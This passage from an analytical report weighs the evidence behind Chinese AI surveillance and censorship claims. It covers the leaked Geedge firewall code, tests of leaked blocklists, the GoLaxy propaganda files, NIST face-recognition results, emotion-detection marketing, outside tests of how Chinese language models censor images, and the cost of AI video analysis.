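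The records can show how far a single function has been deployed in different countries. According to notes on the leak that Lantern also summarises, Geedge wrote software for Myanmar to block Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, and tested it for Ethiopia but had not fully deployed it there. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* argues that software updates can let foreign clients "inherit" functions first tested in China. This can happen, but the Ethiopian case suggests that each customer's network needs its own work.

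Source code allows a more direct check, because anyone who can assemble it can run it. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran a local copy of TSG, which showed that the basic product exists and runs. They also established which kinds of traffic it could read and how customers write its blocking rules.

They also found quirks in Geedge's code, such as home-made random number generators and odd ways of reading traffic. These quirks work as fingerprints because two teams working separately would be unlikely to make the same choices. Ablove and colleagues found the same quirks in the Great Firewall, but the match covers only part of it. Chinese censors run three known systems that send false answers when someone looks up a banned site, and only one of them behaved like Geedge's code, according to Risky Business'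 *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

Risky Business concludes that the Chinese government uses the Geedge device as part of the firewall, but the matching fingerprints could also have another explanation. TSG still relies on a MESA program called SAPP, which the lab began to deploy on a large scale in 2014, four years before Geedge existed. The matching part of the Great Firewall may therefore run the lab's older code rather than the product that Geedge sells abroad. In either case, closely related software runs on a national network.

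The code was also poor. Ablove and colleagues describe a patchwork of transitional fixes and code copied from other sources, written in a language where small mistakes can crash a program. Even a fragile censorship system can block many websites.

Running a copy of the firewall could not test everything on InterSecLab's list, because a laboratory has no protests to analyse or crowds of phone users to follow. It also could not show whether the reputation scores are meaningful, since software can give every user a score whether or not it means anything.

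### Testing the leaked domains

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues used the leak for an experiment on live networks. They searched the files, including images and old versions of the code, for anything that looked like a website's domain name. They found 14,365,453 candidates, many of which were file names or scraps of code. They looked up each one from an uncensored connection and kept the 6,915,266 that were real domains.

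They then tested these sites from Guangzhou and Nanjing in China and from Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria, 25 times each, to catch sites that censors block only some of the time. In China they sent look-up requests to addresses where no computer would answer, so any reply had to come from the censor. In the other three countries they tried to open an encrypted connection to each site and recorded whether it broke off at the start. This method is less reliable because connections also fail by accident.

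About 319,000 of the domains were blocked in at least one place. Of these, 298,955, or 93.7 percent, were missing from both lists that censorship researchers normally use. Those lists are Tranco, which ranks the million most popular sites, and a much shorter set of sensitive sites that the research group Citizen Lab maintains.

| Place tested | Leaked domains blocked | Share of all leaked domains | Share of Tranco's popular sites |
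|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou and Nanjing | 218,339 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Algeria | 299 | 0.004% | 0.009% |

The study reveals much more blocking than was previously known, but the 93.7 percent is less remarkable than it sounds. The leaked list is seven times as long as Tranco, so it naturally contains many obscure sites. The two standard lists have about a million entries between them, so at least 85 percent of the leaked domains had to be missing from them, whether or not they were blocked.

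The base-rate problem applies here too. With almost seven million domains to test, even a tiny rate of accidental failures could make thousands of sites look blocked when they aren't. In Algeria, the same method found only 299 blocked domains, or one in 23,000, so accidental failures there can't have been more common than that. The rate of apparent blocking was ten times higher in Myanmar and several hundred times higher in Pakistan. Unless the networks in those countries are far less reliable than Algeria's, most of the blocking found there is real.

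Censors in the places tested blocked fewer than one in twenty of the leaked domains, so the results don't support the description of these domains in the introduction to *Geedge Cases* as a guide to "what governments pay to block". Sheffey and colleagues themselves write that actual blocklists are rare in the leak. Chinese censors blocked leaked domains at four times the rate of popular sites, but censors in the other three countries blocked them less often than popular sites. Outside China, therefore, a domain's appearance in Geedge's files is no sign that anyone has blocked it.

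A blocked connection also doesn't show whose equipment blocked it. Pakistan already had a monitoring system from Sandvine, a Canadian company, when Geedge arrived in 2023 and built on the same hardware. The researchers could not find suitable connections in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia, so they tested only two of the four named foreign customers.

The blocking also covers non-political content. One file of adult websites contains 24,219 of the blocked domains. A document about a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou describes a list of permitted websites and rules against gambling sites and fraudulent apps.

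The largest source of blocked domains, with 57,362, was a file labelled E21, Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The file was in the MESA laboratory's code, and the names in it seem to have been collected by tapping a network rather than taken from a published ranking. This fits InterSecLab's finding, reported by Global Voices, that Geedge staff in China manage foreign systems remotely and share data about their users with students at the lab. Students could only study Ethiopian traffic if equipment in Ethiopia had collected it, so the two findings make it very likely that the system there was installed, connected and recording what people did online.

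In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found no evidence in the files that China was secretly accessing its customers' data through a back door. But staff who run a customer's system from Beijing have little need for a back door to access its data.

### The profiling project

Blocking a website on a list is fairly easy, since the customer decides what goes on the list. Geedge's researchers also worked on a much harder task, predicting which people might cause political trouble. Benson and Goldstein read the minutes and progress reports of the company's research teams and published their analysis in May 2026.

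The teams were exploring whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could analyse the huge amounts of data that Geedge's equipment intercepts. They wanted to link people's movements to their online activity in real time, build behavioural profiles of people they deemed "harmful", and predict what those people might do next and with whom.

The project then ran short of the chips that train and run AI models, a problem the researchers call "GPU limitations" in the files from 2024. After that they turned to what Benson and Goldstein call legacy methods, mainly knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links, for example between a person and the people they contact. They also looked for ways to adapt models on the chips they had, A800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules.

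Researchers who have made slow progress have some incentive to blame their equipment, and the order of events doesn't prove that the shortage caused the change of method. Knowledge graphs are cheap and easy to check, and a team might prefer them for those reasons alone. Benson and Goldstein, who use the shortage to argue for tighter export controls, attribute the change mostly to chips.

The paper says that current capabilities "remain unclear" and that the predictions may be less accurate than the designers hope. Its introduction makes much stronger claims, saying that AI "is now closing that gap" between collecting data and using it, and that data that once required huge numbers of analysts "can now profile individuals at scale". The minutes it describes support the more cautious assessment. They record goals, obstacles and changes of plan, but no test of accuracy and no customer who had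 received a finished product.

Since 2022, Geedge had also worked with MESA in Xinjiang on Cyber Narrator, a system that does more than a firewall but doesn't require prediction. It maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. A related feature sends an alert when a chosen person enters a certain area, changes a SIM card or makes an international call. These functions resemble IJOP's simple rules, so the turn to simpler methods offers little reassurance to the people being monitored.

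News coverage of the Vanderbilt paper began on 1 June 2026 with a New York Times report, *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026). Other outlets retold the story, among them NDTV and LatestLY's *China's Hydra-Style AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*. The OECD's database of AI incidents also has a software-generated entry, *Chinese AI Surveillance System Predicts Potential Dissenters* (2026), with a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views.

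| Source | Wording | What a reader would think exists |
|---|---|---|
| Benson and Goldstein | Researchers were "exploring" the idea, and capabilities "remain unclear" | A research project |
| Barnes | China "aims" AI at prediction, and the company "struggled" | A research project in difficulty |
| NDTV | The company is "on the verge of" making a film plot real | A nearly finished product |
| LatestLY | A "Hydra-Style" system "could predict" critics | A system that may already work |
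| OECD | The system "predicts" dissenters, with "realized harm" | A system in use that has hurt people |

NDTV did report that American chip restrictions seemed to have slowed Geedge. The OECD entry leaves out the shortage and the doubts about capability, and reports that Geedge "has developed" the tools. None of the later wording is based on newer evidence. A present-tense headline from June 2026 describes minutes from 2024, so it could overstate or understate Geedge's progress. Since then, Geedge may have dropped the project, or it may have got much further using newer, better Chinese language models.

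### GoLaxy's sales pitch

GoLaxy, another company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, monitors social media for the authorities and offers to steer the discussion. In August 2025, Goldstein and Benson reported having 399 pages of its internal documents, which a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked. Its main product, a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro, is supposed to profile individual users and write posts to influence them.

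Some of these documents are sales material. Goldstein told The Record it was alarming to see photos of Americans "in the deck", meaning a slide presentation. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the files present GoPro as a comprehensive solution. The leak is evidence that the company made these claims, which its public denials might otherwise have put in doubt, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

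An earlier leak had the same mixture. In 2024 someone published hundreds of pages from I-Soon, a hacking contractor with ties to the Ministry of Public Security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the files included contracts, client lists and marketing presentations, and that two employees confirmed the leak. Their confirmation supports the authenticity of both the contracts and the presentations, but only the contracts show what a customer agreed to buy.

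A pitch to officials may be a little more accurate than an advertisement because a ministry can ask for a demonstration, but GoLaxy had to compete for business. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a fragmented market in which many companies sell local governments overlapping products for monitoring public opinion. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article on both leaks arguing that financial targets and competitive bids shape Chinese censorship as much as ideology does.

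GoLaxy's claim to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, is credible because former American officials said US intelligence had confirmed it, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. The company also told the newspaper it had no affiliation with any government body, although its website listed the Academy as its founder.

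The data collection figures in the GoLaxy files are believable because public posts are easy to collect. The files mention 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and only 10,000 from Facebook, a figure too small to be a likely sales exaggeration. GoLaxy also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but The New York Times found nothing in the documents to show whether these were detailed psychological studies or just photographs with short biographies.

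Claims about what the product can do are the least reliable. GoLaxy wrote that GoPro "already possesses the ability" to follow political situations, target people in real time and create high-quality content. It added that the system had produced "certain political effects". The vagueness of that phrase counts slightly against the claim, because a company with a clear success would presumably have described it to a buyer.

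The files are more useful where they cover particular campaigns. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's covid policies, with little apparent effect. In Hong Kong, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages that played down opposition to the 2020 security law. In December 2023, it recommended messages to use before Taiwan's election. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoPro had generated and sent any propaganda automatically.

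Outsiders could look up some of the fake accounts, which is a better test than reading the slides. Ohlberg reports that researchers who did so found the accounts at an early stage of development and not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. She says fully autonomous systems seem to be mostly still in testing, and human operators still do much of the work. She also warns against underestimating these companies, partly because language models help with one of their main problems, a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

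Goldstein and Benson made much stronger claims. In a guest essay they called AI propaganda "operational" and "sophisticated", and the web page for their archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, describes a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) is only slightly more careful, adding the word "apparently". The documents support the view that GoLaxy had government clients, ran some campaigns and wanted to automate them, but they don't establish the claimed scale or sophistication. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that GoLaxy was "an incredibly important company" but that the question was whether it could do what it claimed. He said information operations "are harder than they sound".

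Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. GoLaxy has since announced that it uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model far better than any available to it when it wrote those documents, so its product may now do some of what they claimed. An analyst could normally check this against later contracts, but Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units, unlike town governments, seldom publish details of what they buy, and GoLaxy made its largest promises to those customers.

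## What do outside tests of the equipment show?

In the Geedge and GoLaxy files, engineers and salespeople describe their own products. Outsiders can sometimes test the equipment itself, or at least software from the same companies. Face recognition is the best-tested technology because the US standards agency NIST invites developers from any country to submit programs. NIST's results are the strongest evidence that some of Chinese officials' claims are true.

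### How NIST tests face recognition

Developers send NIST finished programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers without examining how they work. Developers have never seen the photo collections used in the tests, so they can't train their programs on them. The main collection for NIST's 2019 report held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

In the one-to-many test, NIST loads a database of faces into the program and runs two sets of searches. The first set uses new photos of people in the database. The second uses photos of people who are not in it, so any match above the threshold is a false positive. NIST adjusts the threshold until a fixed share of the second set produces a false positive, then counts how many people in the first set the program misses. In results from early 2024, the fixed share was three searches in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition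 takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*.

Unlike *People's Daily*, NIST states what its percentages measure, so readers can work out what they would mean in use. At three false positives per 1,000 searches, a station that ran one search for each of its 100,000 daily passengers would get about 300 false alerts a day.

ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that by July 2024 a program from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 percent of the people it should have found. By then, the best software could therefore reach the accuracy that *People's Daily* claimed for Skynet in 2018, at least with still photographs in a laboratory.

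### Where Chinese developers stand

Chinese companies have been near the top of NIST's facial recognition rankings for years. In August 2020 they took seven of the top ten places in the one-to-one test, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Dahua, which the United States has restricted, was in the top five, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. In the one-to-many results of early 2024, NEC led half the categories and the Chinese firms Cloudwalk and SenseTime led the rest. Cloudwalk was best on border photos and full-profile faces, and SenseTime on webcam images and one set of police mugshots. In March 2026 Cloudwalk was still among the most accurate of more than 350 programs in the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

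IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced in August that its software came first in most categories of the newest one-to-many results, including a search among 12 million people. A company chooses which of its results to advertise, but NIST publishes the rankings, so a false claim to first place would be easy to expose. The announcement does not mention Chinese developers, whose software could be excellent even if it came second to IDEMIA's. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may not be comparable, because NIST closed its tests for part of 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new data, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reported.

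SenseTime, which had sold systems to more than 40 Chinese police forces by 2018, can make software that finds one face among millions. That is strong evidence against the view that Chinese face recognition is mostly for show. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the program a company submits, which may be better than the one a county police bureau installed five years ago.

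Newer face recognition software can be much more accurate than older software. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST scientists who run the tests, compared programs on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 program gave the pair a similarity score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would equal or beat. Programs from 2024 and 2025 gave it scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was already reporting 99.8 percent accuracy in 2014, so a score near 100 percent on one test evidently left room for much improvement on others.

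### From portraits to street video

Faces are harder for software to recognise in street camera footage than in portraits, for reasons that Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) explain in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*. The software has to find each face in a crowded scene, whatever its size and angle, and follow it as the person moves behind other people. Motion blurs the picture, and compression removes detail. With poor images, strangers can score as high as true matches, so the operator has to raise the match threshold and miss more of the people on the watchlist. The software also can't recognise people whose faces the camera never captures, for example because they are looking at their phones.

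They concluded that video could come close to the accuracy of passport gates only if the pictures were as good, which they called "a very difficult goal". The programs they tested dated from 2015. In 2024 NIST ran the test again with 31 programs from 11 developers. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best programs from the two rounds. A program missed someone if it never identified them during the clip.

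| Scene | People in database | Missed by best program, 2015 | Missed by best program, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport-style concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television and press footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

After these improvements, poor results from 2015 or 2018 are weak evidence that cameras can't recognise people in the street now. The glasses that Zhengzhou police used in 2018 worked only if a person stood still for several seconds. By 2024 the best program missed about one person in 100 in a public space where some of the cameras were old models.

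Still, the conditions were much easier than the ones officials describe. No database held more than 48,000 people, a tiny fraction of China's national watchlist. NIST also allowed a fairly generous number of false positives, such as ten in about 48 hours of concourse footage, or five a day for a camera running continuously. A thousand cameras in similarly busy places would produce 5,000 a day. Police who could not check that many would have to raise the match threshold, and would then miss more than 5 percent of the people on their list.

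The test in the last row of the table comes closest to checking the claim that Skynet works "at any angle". The footage shows celebrities, often with their heads turned far to the side, and the database photos were also unposed. The best program missed one appearance in five.

In a new part of the 2024 test, programs could recognise people filmed from 300 metres away even when warm air distorted the picture, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The people filmed were cooperating, and the cameras had long lenses.

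SenseTime, Megvii, Cloudwalk and Hikvision did not take part in NIST's 2024 video test. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) says that entry was free and open to developers everywhere, and that the US intelligence community's research agency paid for part of the work. The agency's involvement may have put Chinese firms off, though several of them enter NIST's other tests. The claim that Chinese software does as well on street video is therefore an inference from its scores on still photos. It is a reasonable inference, because Cloudwalk and SenseTime did best in categories with awkward angles and poor cameras.

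### The errors that remain

In a talk on whether face recognition was a solved problem, Grother showed how far it had come by putting his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people. Ten programs then searched for it using newer and older photos of him. Some photos, including one in full profile and one taken 17 years after the portrait, brought it up in first place with a high score. Three others were harder. One produced only a weak match, another produced a match from a single Chinese program, which ranked the portrait 15th, and the third didn't bring it up in any program's first 50 results. Searches for one man can't measure overall accuracy, but the hard cases show that even the best programs still fail on some pictures of a person whose portrait is in the database.

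Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which operators can expect the software to work. Ideally the head should be turned or tipped no more than about five degrees from the camera. Software often succeeds well outside this range, as it did with the profile photo, but it misses more true matches and accepts more false ones as the head turns away. Very small images are especially risky. When Grother shrank a face to 32 by 24 pixels, the software gave it a high score in a comparison with a stranger's face. A distant face in a street camera's picture can therefore cause a false alert as well as a miss.

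Old photos are another weakness. A 2024 program from the American company Clearview AI failed to recognise 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men from photos taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. This would affect police searching ID photos for a student protester in their early twenties. The program was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

The mix of people in the database also changes the error rate. In one of Grother's examples, a threshold meant to produce false positives in 2 of every 1,000 searches produced them in 1 of every 16 for East Asian women, about 30 times the intended rate. Developers can correct for this by using Chinese faces to set the threshold, as Chinese developers surely do, but the resulting higher threshold causes more misses. A system that scores well on an international collection of faces therefore won't necessarily do as well on a database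 in which nearly everyone is Chinese.

### What a software test leaves out

NIST tests only the facial recognition program, but a police system also includes the camera, its location, the database and the officer who reviews the results. How police set up the search can matter as much as the software. Detectives often have the program return a fixed number of the most similar faces, rather than only those that score above a threshold. If the culprit is not in the database, every face it returns is wrong, and only the officer can stop the error. Grother describes two cases in which police arrested the wrong man after a search, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey.

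Regulators can examine the whole system, which NIST doesn't do. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. Hom and colleagues quote its finding that the system "generated thousands of false-positive matches". By then the best programs in NIST's tests were making very few errors, so the case shows how badly a shop can use a technology that performs well in the laboratory. But nobody can calculate an error rate from "thousands" of false matches, or from Skynet's 2,000 arrests.

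Outside tests of the complete system in use are rare. The London police trials are the best example, and no Chinese police force is known to have allowed anything similar.

### Journalists' demonstrations

Demonstrations for reporters can involve the complete system, but under conditions that favor the police. When police found John Sudworth of the BBC in seven minutes, the cameras, the database and the officers all had to work together. The police knew the day and city of the search in advance and had a recent photograph of him. Their watchlist could have contained only his name, and a British man is easy to pick out in most Chinese crowds, with or without software.

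One success is also weak evidence of how often a system works, since even a system that found people one time in five would sometimes pass a single demonstration. The Hunan student's similar result makes a very unreliable system less likely, but two arranged successes are still a small sample, and police have no reason to publicise failed attempts. The public also didn't learn how many other people the cameras flagged during those seven minutes. The broadcast would have looked much the same if officers had dismissed 30 wrong matches on a screen before finding Sudworth.

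A more informative test would use about 20 volunteers of different ages, half of them on the watchlist and half not. The police would not know the day or the part of town. Some volunteers would wear hats or keep their heads down. Observers would record every alert to count misses and false positives. This would cost little more than the television version, and a police force confident in its 99.8 percent figure should be willing to agree to it.

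In December 2019 Feng, a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, looked for surveillance cameras without police help. In *How China Is Using Facial Recognition Technology*, she describes walking around her Beijing neighbourhood with a colleague to find cameras listed in an exposed database. A security researcher, John Wethington, had found the database that spring, with the coordinates of hundreds or even thousands of cameras. The database compared faces from the street with faces that police had collected, and labelled people by ethnicity and by whether they had a beard or were wearing a mask. Near a car park, Feng and her colleague spotted what looked like one of the cameras.

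Nobody had arranged the walk, so police could not prepare for it. Although the walk tested no software, this makes it better evidence of whether the system was installed in ordinary places than Sudworth's search was. The evidence is still modest, because a white camera on a pole looks the same whether or not it recognises faces. The database is stronger evidence that the cameras were connected to police records. Neither the walk nor the database could show whether the matches, or the labels for beards and ethnicity, were correct. Feng reported that accuracy still depended on weather and lighting, and that the feeling of being watched seemed to deter people more than the technology did.

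### Cameras that measure bodies and motives

At the police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera maker Tiandy showed a device meant to read the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people at once. Zhang reports that people stood in front of it for about ten seconds and that the company claimed more than 90 percent accuracy. Tiandy recommended putting four cameras where suspects wait for interrogation, to monitor two dozen people and warn of medical emergencies.

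The claim is vague but easy to check. A buyer could stand 50 people in front of the camera and compare its readings with those from an arm cuff and a finger clip. "More than 90 percent accurate" might mean that readings are within 10 percent of the true value. A blood pressure of 120 could then appear as anything from 108 to 132. That is poor for medicine but might be enough to catch a serious collapse. The phrase might instead mean that up to one reading in ten is wrong. A full waiting area of 24 people, with four measurements each, could then produce nearly ten wrong readings every time the cameras measured everyone.

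Claims about "core motivation" are vague, but their more serious problem is that physical signs don't reveal motives. A camera that measured heart rate perfectly would still not show why someone's heart was beating fast. People waiting for a police interrogation are frightened whether or not they have done anything, and some are ill or have just climbed the stairs. Faces are just as ambiguous. People scowl when they concentrate, smile when they are embarrassed and keep a straight face when they are furious, and these habits differ between people and between cultures. Better cameras and more training data can make the measurement of a scowl more accurate, but they can't show the motive behind it.

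Companies also have no obvious way to check whether emotion-recognition software is right. A face match can be checked against an identity card, but no document records what a suspect was feeling, and the suspect has reasons to lie about it. Developers can hire actors to look angry or guilty and count how often the software agrees, but a good score would only show that it recognises acting. A vendor could therefore honestly report 95 percent accuracy for a product that can't detect what a real suspect feels.

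NIST's face tests do not support these claims. Grother and colleagues listed emotional state, suspicious behaviour and intent among the things their evaluation did not cover. A supplier's high NIST ranking for matching faces is not evidence that its software can detect any of these.

A motive detector that doesn't work can still do harm, because officers who see a red warning beside a suspect's face may press harder for a confession, much as police in Zhengzhou used their glasses on the heroin smuggler. The error would be hard to notice, since a confession would seem to confirm the reading.

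### Testing how language models censor

Outsiders could take apart the Xinjiang police app and run Geedge's firewall only because someone had leaked them. The public can use Chinese language models, so outsiders can test them without a leak. In *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined how these models handle politically sensitive pictures. Earlier research had mostly looked at text.

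Ryan and colleagues showed the models 200 images that were likely to trigger censorship. They recorded how often the models responded, which keywords appeared in the answers, what language the answers were in, and how far apart the answers were in meaning. Comparing meaning matters because a model can censor without refusing, for example by describing a photograph of a banned protest as a crowd in a square. The researchers found that image censorship happens at several layers of the system.

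An outside test using pictures is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because the companies did not choose the questions and anyone with the same pictures can repeat the test. A refusal does not by itself prove censorship, since the model may have failed to recognise the picture. Comparing its answers with those of foreign models, and with its own answers about harmless pictures, helps to show which happened. A tester can also compare a model running on a private computer with the same model on the company's website. If only the website refuses, the company has probably added a filter outside the model. If both refuse, the censorship is probably in the model itself.

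Ryan and colleagues picked images they expected to trigger censorship, so the share the models censored doesn't show how often ordinary users run into it. Companies also update their models often, so a result from 2025 may no longer hold for the current version.

Chinese officials set their own test in a 2025 national standard, which tells companies to check their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Companies must also have people inspect at least 4,000 items from each collection of training data, and at least 96 percent of those items must be acceptable. A collection of 100 million items could pass with four million unacceptable ones in it. Officials writing for engineers therefore seem to accept that censorship will be imperfect.

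The image test supports ASPI's claims only about the models it tested. The same report describes AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and its summary says AI is turning state control into "a precision instrument". Its evidence on those subjects comes from case studies, procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, none of which measures precision. Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 job postings for online censors and concluded that the system still depends on people for the cultural and political judgement that software lacks, which counts against the claim of precision. They expect that dependence to shrink as the technology improves.

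## Can AI models combine the data and predict unrest, as officials say?

In August 2026 the state magazine Beijing Review credited AI with much of China's safety and listed "predictive crime prevention" among its uses. The article, *AI-empowered safety* (2026), uses one phrase for several abilities, as official writing on the subject typically does. The phrase could mean joining the records that different agencies hold on a person, describing what a camera sees, or forecasting who will commit a crime or join a protest. The evidence is much better for the first two than for forecasting, so a claim about "prediction" often sounds more credible than it should.

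### Joining the records

In September 2017 China's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the party's top leadership body on using AI to predict threats to social order. Schwarck (2017) explains in *Behind the Golden Shield* why the police needed to reorganise first. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, branches such as criminal investigation and counter-terrorism each treated intelligence as their own property. Officers threw away what they could not use or kept it from other branches for fear of helping rivals.

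Police chiefs agreed in 2004 to set up new intelligence departments at every level from the county to the ministry, which would combine what the branches collected. By 2015 these departments had about 28,000 analysts, according to a Chinese researcher whom Schwarck cites. Schwarck concluded in 2017 that the reform gave every department and region access to the same information.

That conclusion was premature. Nextgov's *What Do China's Police Collect on Citizens in Order to Predict Crime?* (2017) reported that the regulation behind Police Cloud dated only from 2015. A police handbook published by Tsinghua University in 2018 was still explaining how to build the common formats needed to share data. NetAskari, who read the handbook, found a proposal to assign each of 1.3 billion people a single hash calculated from several identifiers, so that even someone without a national ID would have one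 searchable code. The handbook also warned that searching so much data could take a long time.

By 2025 police data was less fragmented, but the problem remained. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) writes that cities and provinces had bought from different companies, and that police software often did not work with other services in the same city. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, were the first to share big data across provincial borders, followed by a group around Shanghai with 174 million. Weber infers that the party can monitor a fifth of the population on a pair of screens. But sharing some data between provinces does not put every resident's records in one place, and Weber adds that information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

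In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study published on 30 November, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) call the turn to AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". They write that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. AI platforms are meant to give the centre a better view of that bureaucracy. Nine years after Meng's briefing, the agencies still have the divisions that the earlier reform was supposed to overcome.

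Agencies that record the same national ID number can still link their files with ordinary database software. Language models can help by reading free-text police reports, matching different versions of an address and summarising long files. But they can't use a file that a rival department refuses to share, or detect that an official in Xinjiang recorded, without checking, that a villager was working in the fields.

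There is fairly strong evidence that some police forces have combined records locally. The Zhangjiakou test platform held real data on train seats and ski gates. Zheng reports that it also logged fuel consumption, shopping and visits to "petition areas", and charted who knew whom based on how often cameras recorded people together. According to Vivian Wang's New York Times report *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025), the state-owned company SDIC Intelligence won a $2 million deal in 2024 to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact books.

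So it is quite believable that police in a well-funded city can see a resident's train journeys, hotel stays and phone contacts in one search, but much less certain that an officer in any county can do this for any citizen.

### Describing what a camera sees

Older police software could find a person in stored video from a picture but not from a written description. For *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* in the Financial Times, Olcott (2026) reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people who knew the contracts. Local governments were buying systems with built-in vision and language models, which let an officer find footage by typing "a woman wearing a red hat". Some systems also raise alerts for erratic driving, growing crowds, or people who linger by bridges and might be suicidal.

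The upgrade followed a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, as violent street attacks were becoming more common. Police in Datong wanted cameras that recognise gender, posture and clothing. The individual purchases are modest. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about 5,100 yuan ($760) each. Budgets in the 12 tenders ranged from just under one million yuan to about ten million per district, while analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment at 300 billion yuan. Olcott concludes that authorities are adding AI to what they already own.

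The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* retold the story and said that authorities were equipping "millions of old cameras", but Olcott gives no such number. Even if all 12 tenders were worth ten million yuan, they would pay for only about 23,000 cameras at Yaodu's price. There are surely many other tenders, and some police forces keep their old cameras and replace only the local servers, which costs less per camera. Police could therefore have millions of upgraded cameras, but the tenders don't establish that they do.

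Some of Olcott's sources gave reasons to expect slow progress. A Hikvision salesperson, who had little reason to make this up, said that some authorities were reluctant to replace all their cameras because AI models could cost up to three times as much. Some local governments had paid late or not at all, and a person with direct knowledge said that Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024 because of unpaid bills.

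The search function is very likely real. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) discusses another Financial Times article, on Israel, Iran and Russia. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept almost any question, such as a request for two men handing a bag to each other. A European official whose country uses the technology called it "the holy grail of surveillance". Anyone can check the basic ability by showing a photograph to a public chatbot and asking what the people in it are wearing. Distant figures on a wet night are harder to search for, and police have not said how often their searches miss the person they want.

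### How many cameras can AI watch?

Whether police can afford to have AI watch everything depends on how many pictures it must process. Suppose a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds. A million cameras would then produce 100,000 frames a second. The number of chips needed is:

chips = cameras ÷ (seconds between frames × frames one chip can process per second)

The last figure varies greatly with the chip, the size of the model and how much it writes about each picture. Olcott's report gives no rate for the equipment that Chinese police are buying, so the table uses three assumed rates. A large model that writes a long description should process roughly one frame a second, and a small model that writes a few words or only sorts the picture into categories should process roughly 100. The rent is based on an assumed price of $2 an hour for a data-centre chip. Weber's figure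 of 700 million cameras for the whole country presumably includes many that police can't access.

| Frames per chip per second (assumed) | Chips for one million cameras | Rent per camera per year | Chips for 700 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $1,750 | 70 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | $175 | 7 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | $17.50 | 700,000 |

At the middle rate, watching a million cameras would cost about $175 million a year, which a large, rich city or a province could afford. Watching all 700 million would cost about $120 billion a year, nearly three times the total cost of the first generation of equipment. Even with small models, the national bill would be about $12 billion a year. China is also short of chips, which hampered Geedge's work on prediction.

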